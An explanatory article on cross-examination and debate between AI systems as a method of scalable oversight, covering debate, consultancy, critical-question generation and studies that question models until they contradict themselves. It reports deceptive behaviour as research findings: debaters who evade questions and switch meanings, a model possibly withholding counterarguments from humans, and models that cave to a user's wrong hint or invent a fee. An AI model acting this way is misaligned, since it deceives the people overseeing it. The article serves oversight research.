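# Cross-examination between AI systems as a way to expose hidden assumptions and biases

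## What cross-examination between AI systems is supposed to reveal

In cross-examination between AI systems, one model (the challenger) questions another (the respondent) about its claims and can use the answers against it. A third party (the judge), either human or machine, reads the exchange and decides what to believe. Researchers hope the questioning will expose unstated premises that an argument depends on. They also hope it will expose biases, meaning systematic influences on a conclusion from factors that have no bearing on whether it is true.

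The idea comes from work on scalable oversight, which looks for ways that weaker supervisors can oversee stronger AI systems. Developers commonly train a language model by asking people to rate its answers and rewarding the model for high ratings. This works until the raters can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, at which point the training rewards whatever looks good. In *Writeup*, their account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers.

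The worry has become more practical now that AI agents do research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that training pressure will push the agents' mistakes toward those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that some AI-written solutions may rest on arguments humans cannot evaluate. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the general strategy as reducing a hard question to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. Debate is one way to do that.

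### The debate proposal

In debate, two AI models argue against each other before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed it as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Christiano had been looking for ways to break complex questions into smaller ones that a model could answer honestly. Irving told Quanta Magazine (*Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*) that debate began as a variant of this approach, in which successive arguments break the question down.

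In a debate, two agents, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. During training, one model plays both sides many times and learns whatever way of arguing wins. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

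Irving and his co-authors illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents think will decide the question, not a full list of considerations about Bali and Alaska.

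This game depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting, but they give reasons to expect the claim to hold. A lie has to be consistent with the facts around it. Suppose only the debaters can see a photograph of a cat, and Bob claims it shows a dog. Alice points to a spot and says it is the cat's green eye. Bob has to call it something else, so he says it is a blade of grass. But then there should be more green above or below it, and there is none. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, uses the same example and compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury.

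The liar also has to defend the falsehood at every step, while the opponent only has to know which part of the claim contains it. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge cannot check the total. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again. After about twenty rounds, the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

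Counting primes suits the procedure because the counts for the parts add up to the count for the whole. Irving and his co-authors concede that it is unclear whether the procedure gives the right outcome when an argument weighs many lines of evidence in a more complicated way. In 2018 they could test the idea only on simple images. Language models have since become capable enough to try it, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a large, highly capable model by debate, with a second language model as the judge.

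### Debate and consultancy

In the original game, Alice and Bob choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters have often instead given one debater the correct answer to defend and the other an incorrect one, to see what happens when one side is wrong. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) calls these set-ups "assigned-role" and those in which a model picks its own side "open-role".

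The judge is usually a weaker model or a person who lacks information the debaters have. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a whole short story but showed the judge only the debaters' arguments and the brief quotations they chose.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as the comparison for debate. The judge faces a single expert, the consultant, who argues for one of two answers and has an even chance of being assigned the wrong one. The judge may question the consultant for as long as seems worthwhile. The researchers meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which one person deals with one expert who may be misleading them. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could read as much argument per round as in a debate. Consultancy also resembles everyday chatbot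 use. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

Consultancy and debate differ in who has to think of the objections. In consultancy it is the judge, who knows the least, while in debate it is an opponent who knows as much as the respondent. Comparing the two therefore estimates how much an informed opponent helps a judge.

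A respondent in a plain debate can still ignore a question. Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination in the stricter sense by adding a rule that lets a debater question earlier copies of the opponent and quote the answers to the judge.

### What an argument can hide

"Hidden assumptions and biases" covers at least three different things, and questioning does not reach them equally well.

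An argument can depend on a premise it doesn't state. Bob argues for Bali because it is warmer, but that supports going there only if the traveller can get there, a condition nobody had mentioned until Alice brought up the passport. Bob's reply also leaves out a premise, since two weeks is soon enough only if the trip is more than two weeks away. A challenger who knows the subject can look for such premises by asking what else would have to be true for the conclusion to follow.

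A word or premise can also change its meaning between one step and the next. A juice advertisement might argue that the juice is natural, that natural things are safe, and that the juice is therefore safe. In the first step, "natural" means that the ingredients come from plants, but in the second it has to mean something like "long eaten without harm", because plenty of plants are poisonous. Barnes and her co-authors describe the general pattern as a claim with two readings, one true but useless for the conclusion and the other useful but false. The respondent adopts the first reading when challenged on whether the claim is true, and the second when challenged on whether the conclusion follows. All the premises are stated, but the challenger has to make the respondent settle on one reading before deciding which step to attack.

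A model's bias may not appear anywhere in its argument. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a model that approves one loan application and rejects another, although the two differ only in a single sentence about religious affiliation. If the rejection letter cited a modest income and a short credit history, both statements could be accurate and relevant, and a challenger could test every sentence of the letter without discovering that religion affected the decision. Zhang and colleagues base their whole approach on this distinction between a plausible explanation and one that describes how the model reached its answer. To find the cause here, someone has to change the sentence about religion and run the model again.

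Accounts of debate tend not to distinguish between these cases. CeSIA's *Debate*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, lists "highlighting biases" among the ways a debater's arguments may help the judge, alongside offering rebuttals and raising subtle points the judge might miss. This is reasonable for a bias that shows up as a slanted premise or a one-sided choice of evidence, but much less clear for the loan decision.

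### From flaw to verdict

Even where a flaw is within reach, it affects the judge's decision only if each of the following holds.

1. The flaw leaves a trace in what the respondent says, either in the original argument or under questioning.

2. The challenger notices it. Irving and his co-authors warn that a much stronger Alice could lie in ways Bob cannot refute, and they suggest matching the two by using the same model for both. But a copy may also share the respondent's blind spots.

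3. The challenger has a reason to press the point. This is why the game has a winner and a loser: if both agents could earn a reward for appearing honest, they could agree on lies that sound consistent. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add a stranger possibility, that a model in training might hold back a good counterargument because it does not want humans to know about it.

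4. The respondent cannot slip away. The human debaters who argued for wrong answers in the OpenAI research pretended not to understand a question, or answered it with a question of their own.

5. The judge recognises what the challenger has shown. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may refute it and still lose.

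The chance that a flaw counts against the respondent is the product of these rates, each taken over the flaws that got through the step before, so a bias that leaves no trace cannot affect the verdict, however good the judge is. To use made-up figures, if every flaw leaves a trace, no respondent escapes, the challenger notices 60% of flaws and presses 80% of those, and the judge recognises 70% of the flaws pressed, then about 34% of flaws affect the verdict (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336). None of those three rates is alarming by itself. If only 90% of flaws leave a trace and the respondent evades one challenge in ten, the figure drops to 27%. Pressing every flaw noticed would raise the original 34% to 42%, while noticing 90% of flaws would raise it to 50%.

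A defender of debate can reply that training only needs to catch enough flaws to make flawed arguments a losing strategy. According to Barnes and her co-authors, honesty is the best strategy if the judge prefers it more than 50% of the time against every dishonest strategy. Whether a 34% exposure rate is enough depends on the other 66% of debates. If the judge sides with the honest debater in half of those, honesty wins 67% of debates overall and training favours it. If the unexposed flaw is persuasive enough to win four in five of them, honesty wins only 47% overall and training favours the flawed argument.

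### Why a correct verdict is indirect evidence

Most experiments on debate record whether the judge chose the right answer, because that is easy to score. But accuracy is weak evidence that the debate exposed a flaw. Suppose a judge is right 67% of the time. The judge may have recognised the flaw in a third of the debates and guessed in the rest, or recognised no flaws and relied on a cue that is right two times in three. One such cue is the side the challenger takes at the outset, which a judge can treat as a vote without following any of the reasoning. This possibility deserves attention because Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, attribute most of debate's benefit on their code and logic problems to the critic's opening stance.

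Cross-examination can also expose a real assumption without changing the verdict. Alice's objection about the passport exposes one in the case for Bali, but if expedited service solves the problem, Bali is still the right answer. The exchange then adds nothing to a count of correct verdicts, even though the traveller has learned to apply for a passport this week.

To measure directly whether cross-examination exposes a flaw, researchers must know beforehand where the flaw is. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides long solutions in which experts have marked the errors, so researchers can compare a model's criticism with the experts' markings. This works for a false step or a missing premise, because each can be located in the text. But experts would have nothing to mark in the case of the rejected loan application, because every sentence of the refusal might be true.

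## Finding the premise an argument leaves out

Suppose 100 patients received a new treatment and 100 received an old one, and a model argues that the new treatment is better because more patients survived on it. The argument can fail even if the survival figures are accurate.

| | New treatment | Old treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 72 of 80 survived (90%) | 19 of 20 survived (95%) |
| Severely ill | 8 of 20 survived (40%) | 36 of 80 survived (45%) |
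| All patients | 80 of 100 survived (80%) | 55 of 100 survived (55%) |

The old treatment did better among both the mildly ill and the severely ill. The new one did better overall only because most of its patients were less ill to begin with. The argument that the new treatment is better therefore depends on an unstated premise, roughly that the two groups of patients were alike. A challenger who checks only the stated figures will find nothing wrong.

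### What is missing, formally

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) defines an argument with stated premises P and conclusion c as an enthymeme if P does not entail c, meaning that everything in P could be true while c is false. The table above describes such a case.

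Completing the argument means adding two kinds of implicit element: factual premises (F), and conditionals (R) that license the step from the premises to the conclusion. The reconstruction is complete when everything together entails the conclusion:

P ∪ F ∪ R ⊢ c

For the treatment argument, this gives:

- **P:** Patients on the new treatment survived more often.
- **F:** The two groups of patients were alike.
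- **R:** If patients on one treatment survived more often, and the groups were alike, then that treatment is better.
- **c:** The new treatment is better.

People often leave premises out, usually because stating them would be tedious, but an omission can also protect a weak claim. Pastor and Oostdijk give the example of someone who refuses the COVID vaccine because they want to have babies one day. Nobody would dispute the wish, but the argument relies on the unstated and false claim that the vaccine causes infertility. Pastor and Oostdijk also cite research on Italian campaign slogans, in which voters mostly didn't object to contestable claims when a slogan implied them but objected at once when a trial version stated them. If judges read models' arguments in the same way, getting the premise stated could by itself change what they believe.

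### From a critical question to a premise

One way to find an argument's missing premise is to recognise what kind of argument it is. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued argumentation schemes, common patterns of reasoning that make a conclusion plausible without proving it. Appeals to experts and arguments from analogy are two of them. Each scheme comes with critical questions about how that kind of argument tends to go wrong. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who skips sunscreen because a Dr Smith says it isn't necessary in May. A listener would naturally ask whether Dr Smith knows about skin care, whether other experts agree, and what exactly Dr Smith said.

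The treatment argument infers a cause from a correlation. The standard questions for this scheme are whether the correlation is real, whether it could be a coincidence, and whether some third factor could explain it. In this case, the last question is whether anything else about the patients on the new treatment made them more likely to survive. The argument relies on the answer being no, so the challenger writes down the missing premise that nothing else about these patients made them more likely to survive.

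The challenger can then apply a negation test, which means denying the premise and checking whether the argument still holds. Suppose the patients on the new treatment were younger and less ill. They would probably have survived more often even if the treatment did nothing, so the survival figures no longer support the conclusion, although the new treatment might still be better. Now suppose the candidate premise is that the new treatment comes as a pill. If it comes as an injection instead, the figures support the conclusion as well as before, so the argument doesn't depend on that premise.

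The test also helps to word the premise correctly. "The two groups were alike" is stronger than the argument requires. It doesn't matter if the groups differed in eye colour, and if the patients on the new treatment were *more* ill at the start, the argument becomes stronger, because they survived more often despite a disadvantage. The argument requires only that these patients didn't already have a large enough survival advantage to explain the gap. If a challenger attacks the claim that the groups were alike, the respondent can easily admit that they differed and point out that the difference didn't weaken the argument.

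### Choosing among the possible completions

Every argument has many possible completions, and some are useless. The simplest is a conditional from the premises to the conclusion, such as "if patients on the new treatment survived more often, then the new treatment is better". Adding such a conditional restores entailment in any argument, however bad. Pastor and Oostdijk therefore use entailment only to check that no step is missing. To rule out empty completions, they require the added conditional to follow a recognisable scheme. In the treatment example, the scheme raises the possibility of a third factor, which the bare conditional omits.

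Other premises that could fill the gap are stronger than the argument needs. If doctors had assigned patients to the treatments at random, the groups would probably be comparable. But the argument can still hold without random assignment, for instance if researchers matched the patients by age and severity of illness. Random assignment therefore fails the negation test for a necessary premise, although asking about it is a good way to find out whether the groups were comparable.

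Which premise is missing also depends on what the conclusion means. If "better" means that the treatment keeps more patients alive, its side effects are irrelevant. If it means that doctors should prescribe the treatment, the argument also needs the premise that the side effects are tolerable.

A premise can pass the negation test and still not be worth raising. The argument also fails if the hospital miscounted the deaths, but there is usually little reason to suspect that. A challenger with a limited number of questions should prefer premises that someone could reasonably doubt and that the judge can check. A premise about how ill the patients were at the start meets both conditions, because doctors often choose a treatment by how ill the patient is, and medical records can show how ill each patient was. Pastor and Oostdijk apply a similar filter by having their annotators ignore any unstated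 premise that doesn't take a side on the disputed topic.

The challenger may also attack a premise that the respondent never relied on. Reconstructing an argument requires interpreting it, and a hostile reconstruction can become a straw man. In cross-examination, the challenger can at least ask the respondent which premise it accepts, although the respondent may not give a straight answer.

### Can models ask useful critical questions?

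Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested whether language models can produce critical questions for real arguments. They collected 220 texts from sources including American election debates, a BBC radio programme and an online discussion of airline policy, then generated questions from Walton's templates and with a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled 4,976 of these questions. A question was "useful" if its answer could challenge an argument in the text, "unhelpful" if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and "invalid" if, for example, it was unrelated to the text or too general. In the last round of trials, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

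Eleven models then wrote three questions for each of 34 test texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average, with 57% of its questions rated useful. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 did worst, with 42%. These figures are probably a little low, because the automatic scorer compared each new question with labelled ones and counted it as not useful if none had the same meaning.

This measure is more relevant here than a count of correct verdicts because it scores the questions themselves. But a question can be useful without being about a hidden assumption. About half of the questions from two of the models fitted one of two templates, one of which is a request for the speaker's evidence for a claim. In the treatment argument, such a question might lead to a table of survival rates without anyone asking who the patients were.

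In *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025) describe their winning system for a 2025 competition on the same dataset. A questioner model writes eight candidate questions, and a selector model picks the best three. They entered one version with small open models in both roles, one with GPT-4o as the selector, and one with GPT-4o in both roles. Their best entry scored 67.6% after the organisers hand-marked the questions that the automatic scorer couldn't match.

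Telling the models about argumentation schemes helped only in combination with ordinary prompting. In a trial on 79 texts, 58% of the selected questions were useful without the schemes and 57% with them. When the questioner wrote one set of questions each way and the selector chose from both, the figure rose to 62%. The selector had twice as many questions to choose from in that case, which may explain part of the gain.

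The selector was the weak part of the system. In 2025, models could often write useful questions but were poor at recognising them. Choosing three of the eight questions at random gave 56% useful questions, while the small selector model reached 59% and a perfect selector would have reached 94%. More than half of the candidates were useful, so three good ones were usually available, but the selector mostly failed to tell them apart from the rest. Calvo Figueras and Agerri had the same difficulty when they asked three models to label questions directly. Without labelled examples to compare against, none of the models reached a kappa above 0.1 with the human labels.

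### Do models look for flaws without being told to?

A challenger has instructions to look for faults, unlike a model answering an ordinary question. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, measured how much such instructions matter. They consider inputs made up of premises and a query. If the premises contain a flaw, a valid critique is a passage that identifies and explains that flaw. A model shows premise critique ability if its output contains at least one valid critique.

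The researchers built 1,200 flawed mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty. In one problem, a library has 50 books, of which half are in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish. A later sentence gives the German share as 20%, and the model must find the number of Spanish books. A model can answer "20" without mentioning the contradiction. Other problems contain a false inference from the premises or a mistake in a partly finished solution. The researchers gave the problems to 15 models, both with and without an instruction to check the premises for errors. For some of these models, the table shows the share of problems in which the model reported the flaw.

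| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |

Every model reported more than half of the flaws with the instruction, and none reported more than 41% without it. Some of the models that reason at length before answering identified an inconsistency in their reasoning but left it out of the answer.

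These results are a good reason to use a challenger, because a model that overlooks a bad premise while answering may be able to find it when that is its only task. But Li and colleagues calculated both rates only on flawed problems, so the results don't show how often a model told to look for errors will invent one in a sound problem. The flaws were also in the stated text, and it is easier to see that 10% and 20% conflict than to notice that nobody has mentioned how ill the patients were.

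A later test, *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026), comes closer to testing for missing premises and uses newer models. It contains 4,623 flawed requests to a system that recommends films, books, news, products and local businesses. In one, a user wants a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the catalogue has no information about font size. A model that misses the problem recommends a book anyway and makes up the font size. The models were not told to look for such problems.

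Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 60.0% of the flaws, GPT-5.5 59.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.0%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, detected 19.1%. The leading models were good at explaining the flaws they detected, scoring around 0.9 out of 1 for identifying the cause. Their main weakness was failing to notice that something was wrong. Models did worst when a request left out information needed to answer it. This kind of flaw is the most like an unstated premise, although a gap in a shopping request is usually simpler than a gap in a scientific argument.

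### Checking a reconstruction with logic

Once a model has proposed a missing premise, a computer can check whether the claim follows when that premise is added. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) describes a system that does this. DeepSeek v3.2 receives a premise and a claim and writes one to three statements linking them. Other programs translate all the sentences into logical formulas and treat phrases with similar meanings as equivalent. A solver then checks whether accepting the premises and denying the claim leads to a contradiction, which would mean that the premises entail the claim.

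Feng and Hunter tried this on a set of arguments and a set of short stories with a missing event. The claim should have followed in 250 items from each set, and the table shows how often the solver reached that result.

| Linking statements | Arguments | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| The dataset's own | 29.2% | 52.0% |
| One from the model | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| Three from the model | 56.0% | 71.6% |

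The dataset's own linking statement barely helped, even though it was the correct answer in the original task. This suggests the score depends heavily on whether the statements' wording matches the claim's, and a longer chain has more chances to match. DeepSeek also wrote chains meant not to support the claim, and the system's score for recognising these hardly changed with their length. The experiment used a fixed pair of candidates for each item, so it did not measure whether a model can find the right premise among all possible ones.

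In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), Feng and Hunter applied the method to 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts. The task was to classify each pair as support, contradiction or neither, so guessing would give 33%. Accuracy rose from 42.6% without added premises to 55.5% with four generated steps, and fell slightly with a fifth. However, the model that wrote the steps had been told whether the first statement was meant to support or contradict the second, and was asked to make that relation hold.

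A challenger can use this ability to find what would have to be true for an argument to follow, but it still has to decide whether those premises are true. In one of Feng and Hunter's examples, the argument is that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they smell. With a single step, the model supplies the reasonable premise that odour is a negative environmental impact. With several, it adds that odour indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, and that the gases pollute the air and damage health. The longer chain may pass the solver's check more often, but it also attributes several claims to the speaker that they may never have had in mind.

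### Disagreement about what is missing

People often disagree about which premises an argument leaves out, which makes it hard to score a challenger on finding them. Pastor and Oostdijk trained five annotators and gave them detailed guidelines for labelling 1,482 tweets about vaccines and immigration. At least three people annotated each tweet. Their agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement varied greatly between batches, mainly because different people had worked on them. Annotators completed about seven or eight tweets an hour, and most found more than two hours a day excruciating.

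Some of the disagreement came from tired or careless annotators, but some seems legitimate. For example, one angry tweet accuses the authorities of using false data to recommend vaccines for children. One annotator supplied the premise that using false data this way is an outrage that calls for action. Another supplied a broader premise about a political agenda of control, and a third saw no missing premise.

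In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), Pastor and Oostdijk used these tweets to train models to detect enthymemes. The models only had to detect whether a tweet left out a premise, not identify the premise. They reached an F1 of about 0.67. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects, and a model that always gave the more common answer would score 0.40. Scores barely changed when Pastor and Oostdijk increased the training data from 300 tweets to 1,334, or when they added information about how the parts of each tweet relate to one another.

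Pastor and Oostdijk suggest that the limit may lie in the task, since the annotators disagreed on 37% of the tweets, but this can't be the whole explanation. Even for tweets that all five annotators considered enthymemes, one of the better models gave a probability only slightly above 50%, about the same as for tweets they disagreed on. The models tended to rely on visible signs of argument and to miss arguments whose links the reader has to infer. They were also small classifiers, far less capable than the models that would take part in a debate, so the study gives little reason to expect the same limit in those models.

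Tweets are an especially hard case because they are short and lack context. Experts would probably agree more readily on which premises a clinical comparison requires, but they might still list different ones, so a fair test would have to accept any premise the argument depends on.

There is little evidence on current models. The newest models in these experiments are those Chen and colleagues tested on recommendation requests, and companies have since released stronger ones. The models in the critical-questions and mathematics tests date from 2025 or earlier. None of these experiments measures how well a recent frontier model can name the unstated premises of a complete argument, judged against a list drawn up by experts.

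### Devil's advocates in human groups

Management researchers have scored assumptions more directly, in experiments that compared three ways for groups of people to make a strategic decision. In devil's advocacy, some members propose a plan and others attack it. In dialectical inquiry, the others build a rival plan on opposing assumptions, and the two sides debate. In the consensus approach, members discuss the problem until they agree. For the treatment decision, a devil's advocate would object that the patients may have differed at the start. In dialectical inquiry, the other side would assume that they did differ and argue for the old treatment.

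Both adversarial methods lead to better assumptions and decisions than consensus, according to a summary by Oxford University Press (2020). In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups using either adversarial method produced significantly better assumptions and recommendations than their average member, while consensus groups did not. The researchers concluded that structured conflict makes better use of members' existing abilities. This fits the mathematics results, in which models found many more flaws when instructed to look for them.

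Members of consensus groups were more satisfied than members of groups that used the adversarial methods, and more willing to accept the group's decision. An appointed critic may also be a poor substitute for someone who actually disagrees. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, while in others one member preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement was more effective than devil's advocacy at preventing a group from looking mainly for information that supported its favoured option, though this is a matter of bias more than of unstated premises. A model instructed to criticise a copy of itself is in much the same position as the appointed critic.

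## Questioning a model until it contradicts itself

A challenger that suspects a hidden premise still has to get the respondent to commit to it. Suppose the model that recommended the new treatment says, when asked, that the two groups of patients were equally ill at the start. The challenger then asks how doctors chose who would get which treatment, and the model contradicts itself by answering that they reserved the old one for the sickest patients.

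A contradiction like this proves that at least one of the respondent's statements is false, but not which one. The challenger can find it without having the right answer or looking anything up, but only if the respondent is right about a related fact. If the respondent had also said that doctors assigned the treatments by tossing a coin, its answers would have been consistent and the questioning would not have exposed the false premise.

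### LM vs LM

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a procedure for detecting factual errors. One of their examples starts from a model's false claim that the Greek god of marriage is Hera.

1. **Set-up.** The challenger receives the claim and instructions to question it. It asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife was, and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The respondent now names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and describes Hera as a goddess of marriage and childbirth.
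2. **Follow-up questions.** The challenger reads the answers and can ask more questions, for up to five rounds. Here it asks about the role of Hymenaeus.
3. **Decision.** The challenger declares the claim correct or incorrect. Any other reply counts as a rejection, which happened with 9% to 15% of claims.

The challenger therefore also acts as the judge. GPT-3 questioned itself in one of the three pairings, and ChatGPT questioned itself in another. In the third, ChatGPT questioned the much weaker LLaMA-7B. Having a model question itself is a cleaner test, because the challenger can't catch an error simply by knowing more than the respondent.

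The claims were the models' own answers to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), Natural Questions (real users' queries), and LAMA and PopQA (simple facts rephrased as questions). For comparison, the researchers asked the model whether it was sure, told it to answer "I don't know" when unsure (with and without examples), or used the probability it had assigned to its answer. The table gives F1 scores for detecting false claims when GPT-3 questioned itself.

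| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 28.9 | 31.8 | 32.3 | 34.8 |
| "I don't know" | 42.5 | 46.7 | 52.0 | 43.7 |
| "I don't know", with examples | 56.2 | 60.1 | 63.2 | 50.6 |
| Probability of the answer | 53.2 | 53.9 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| One cross-examination | 74.1 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | 79.3 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
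| Cross-examination without follow-ups | 73.7 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |

Cohen and colleagues summarise their results as catching over 70% of false claims with a precision above 80%, meaning that more than 80% of the rejected claims were false. That summary best fits the majority version, which caught 71% to 84% of false claims across the three pairings, with a precision of 79% to 88%. A single cross-examination by GPT-3 caught 65% to 70%.

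F1 can overstate how well a method works when most claims are false. LLaMA-7B got about three quarters of the PopQA questions wrong, so a challenger that rejected every claim would have had an F1 of about 86, while the majority version scored 82.5. Precision is more informative in this case. Of the claims the majority version rejected, 88% were false, compared with 75% of all claims.

The researchers also report that removing the follow-up questions hurt performance badly, for example from 78.0 to 68.3 on Natural Questions. But the 78.0 came from a vote among three cross-examinations that differed in their follow-up questions, so the version without follow-ups was probably a single run. It scored only 0.2 to 3.9 points lower than a single full cross-examination, so most of the reported benefit may have come from the vote.

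The researchers read 96 of the examinations to see which questions worked. In 87.5% of its correct detections, ChatGPT had asked about something that would have to be true if the claim were true. It also often broke a claim into parts. To check whether Edmund is the second oldest of the Pevensie children in C. S. Lewis's story, it asked for the children's birth order and ages.

The experiment shows that a model's errors often conflict with other statements the same model generates. However, it scored verdicts on single-sentence factual claims, not whether questioning exposed hidden assumptions, and its models are several generations old.

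### Later systems

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cross-examines a model's explanations. It breaks a question and the model's explanation into short statements, looks for links between them, and writes yes-or-no questions along with the answers a consistent model should give. In one case, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items and a Sikh guest hands out flyers. When asked who is giving, the model explains that the Jewish guest is giving items, then answers that the Sikh guest is. The follow-up question is whether donating items implies giving them.

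Human raters gave 45% of the system's questions the top mark, which was reserved for questions that could reveal a contradiction. The best system that used only a language model reached 38.3%. With only 20 starting questions, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance, and the raters did not check whether the questions caught any bias.

*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) questions AI personas, which are models that pose as particular people in surveys or medical training. Each question follows from earlier answers, so the persona has to build on what it has already said. In the paper's illustration, one persona describes itself as a full-time professor and later as a part-time one. The system also checks claims against the web and repeats its opening questions at the end.

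A persona could avoid contradictions by refusing to answer, so the internal consistency score is the harmonic mean of how often it gives a real answer and how often its answers avoid contradicting earlier ones. A persona that dodges half the questions and never contradicts itself scores 67%. Over 50 questions, none of the eight groups of personas matched the combined consistency score of 63 real people.

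A model's working can also contradict its conclusion. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) gave models mathematics problems with a confident but wrong hint from the user. A challenger that wasn't given the right answer then checked only whether the steps supported the conclusion. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B calculated 45 but answered 50, in line with the hint, and returned to 45 after the challenger pointed out the mismatch. The questioning exposed the model's bias towards the user's opinion because the working contained a different number from the answer. Over 500 problems, the hints lowered this model's accuracy from 96.2% to 90.2%, and the questioning raised it to 96.6%.

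Results were worse on 1,000 problems about cause and effect. The challenger detected 77% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model, but about half of the detected errors remained after the model revised its answer. Models also abandoned 21% to 32% of their correct answers.

A change of answer under questioning is weak evidence that the original answer was wrong. In a problem about property fees, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated $9,500. The challenger politely mentioned the user's wrong figure of $11,403 and asked whether a setup fee was missing. The model then invented a fee to make up the difference.

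### Dishonest experts in physics debates

Barnes and colleagues studied people who, unlike these respondents, had a particular reason to evade questions. In their 2019 experiments, one expert argued for the right answer to a physics puzzle and another for a wrong one. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

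In the early debates, even very capable judges who spent about an hour on each one and could question the debaters didn't reliably choose the right side. Honest debaters asked to focus on the faulty step in the argument, but their opponents ignored the request or stalled. When one honest debater asked whether the answer would change if an iceberg's density varied, the opponent asked what "varying" meant and added another question.

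Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by setting the framework first. They broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. An honest debater who could only attack this case tended to do worse than one who presented their own case.

The researchers responded with stricter rules. Both debaters presented a case at the same time, and each then objected to parts of the other's. One disputed objection became the topic of the next round, and so on until the judge had only a narrow claim to assess. This left less room for diversions but made ambiguity a bigger problem, because each argument had a limit of 250 characters and each new round dropped some of the context.

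One dishonest argument was that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement of ice and air may not, so the water needn't spill. If it means the ice and air together, its displacement doesn't increase. The debater switched between the two meanings, as with "natural" in the juice advertisement. Honest debaters could try to explain the switch, but this didn't work reliably with so little space and a judge who was new to the physics.

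### Five primes between 0 and 10

Prime numbers provide a simpler example. There are four primes up to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater claims that there are five, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 when challenged on the lower half, and 5 and 7 when challenged on the upper half. Each list looks right, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes? | Do the halves add up to the whole? |
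|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, because 5 counts twice |
| Excludes 5 | No, only 7 | Yes |

The argument fails under either meaning. In the version Barnes and colleagues describe, the honest debater asks for a definition in mathematical symbols, and the opponent replies that the number must be greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then attacks the claim that there are two such primes. If the opponent had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

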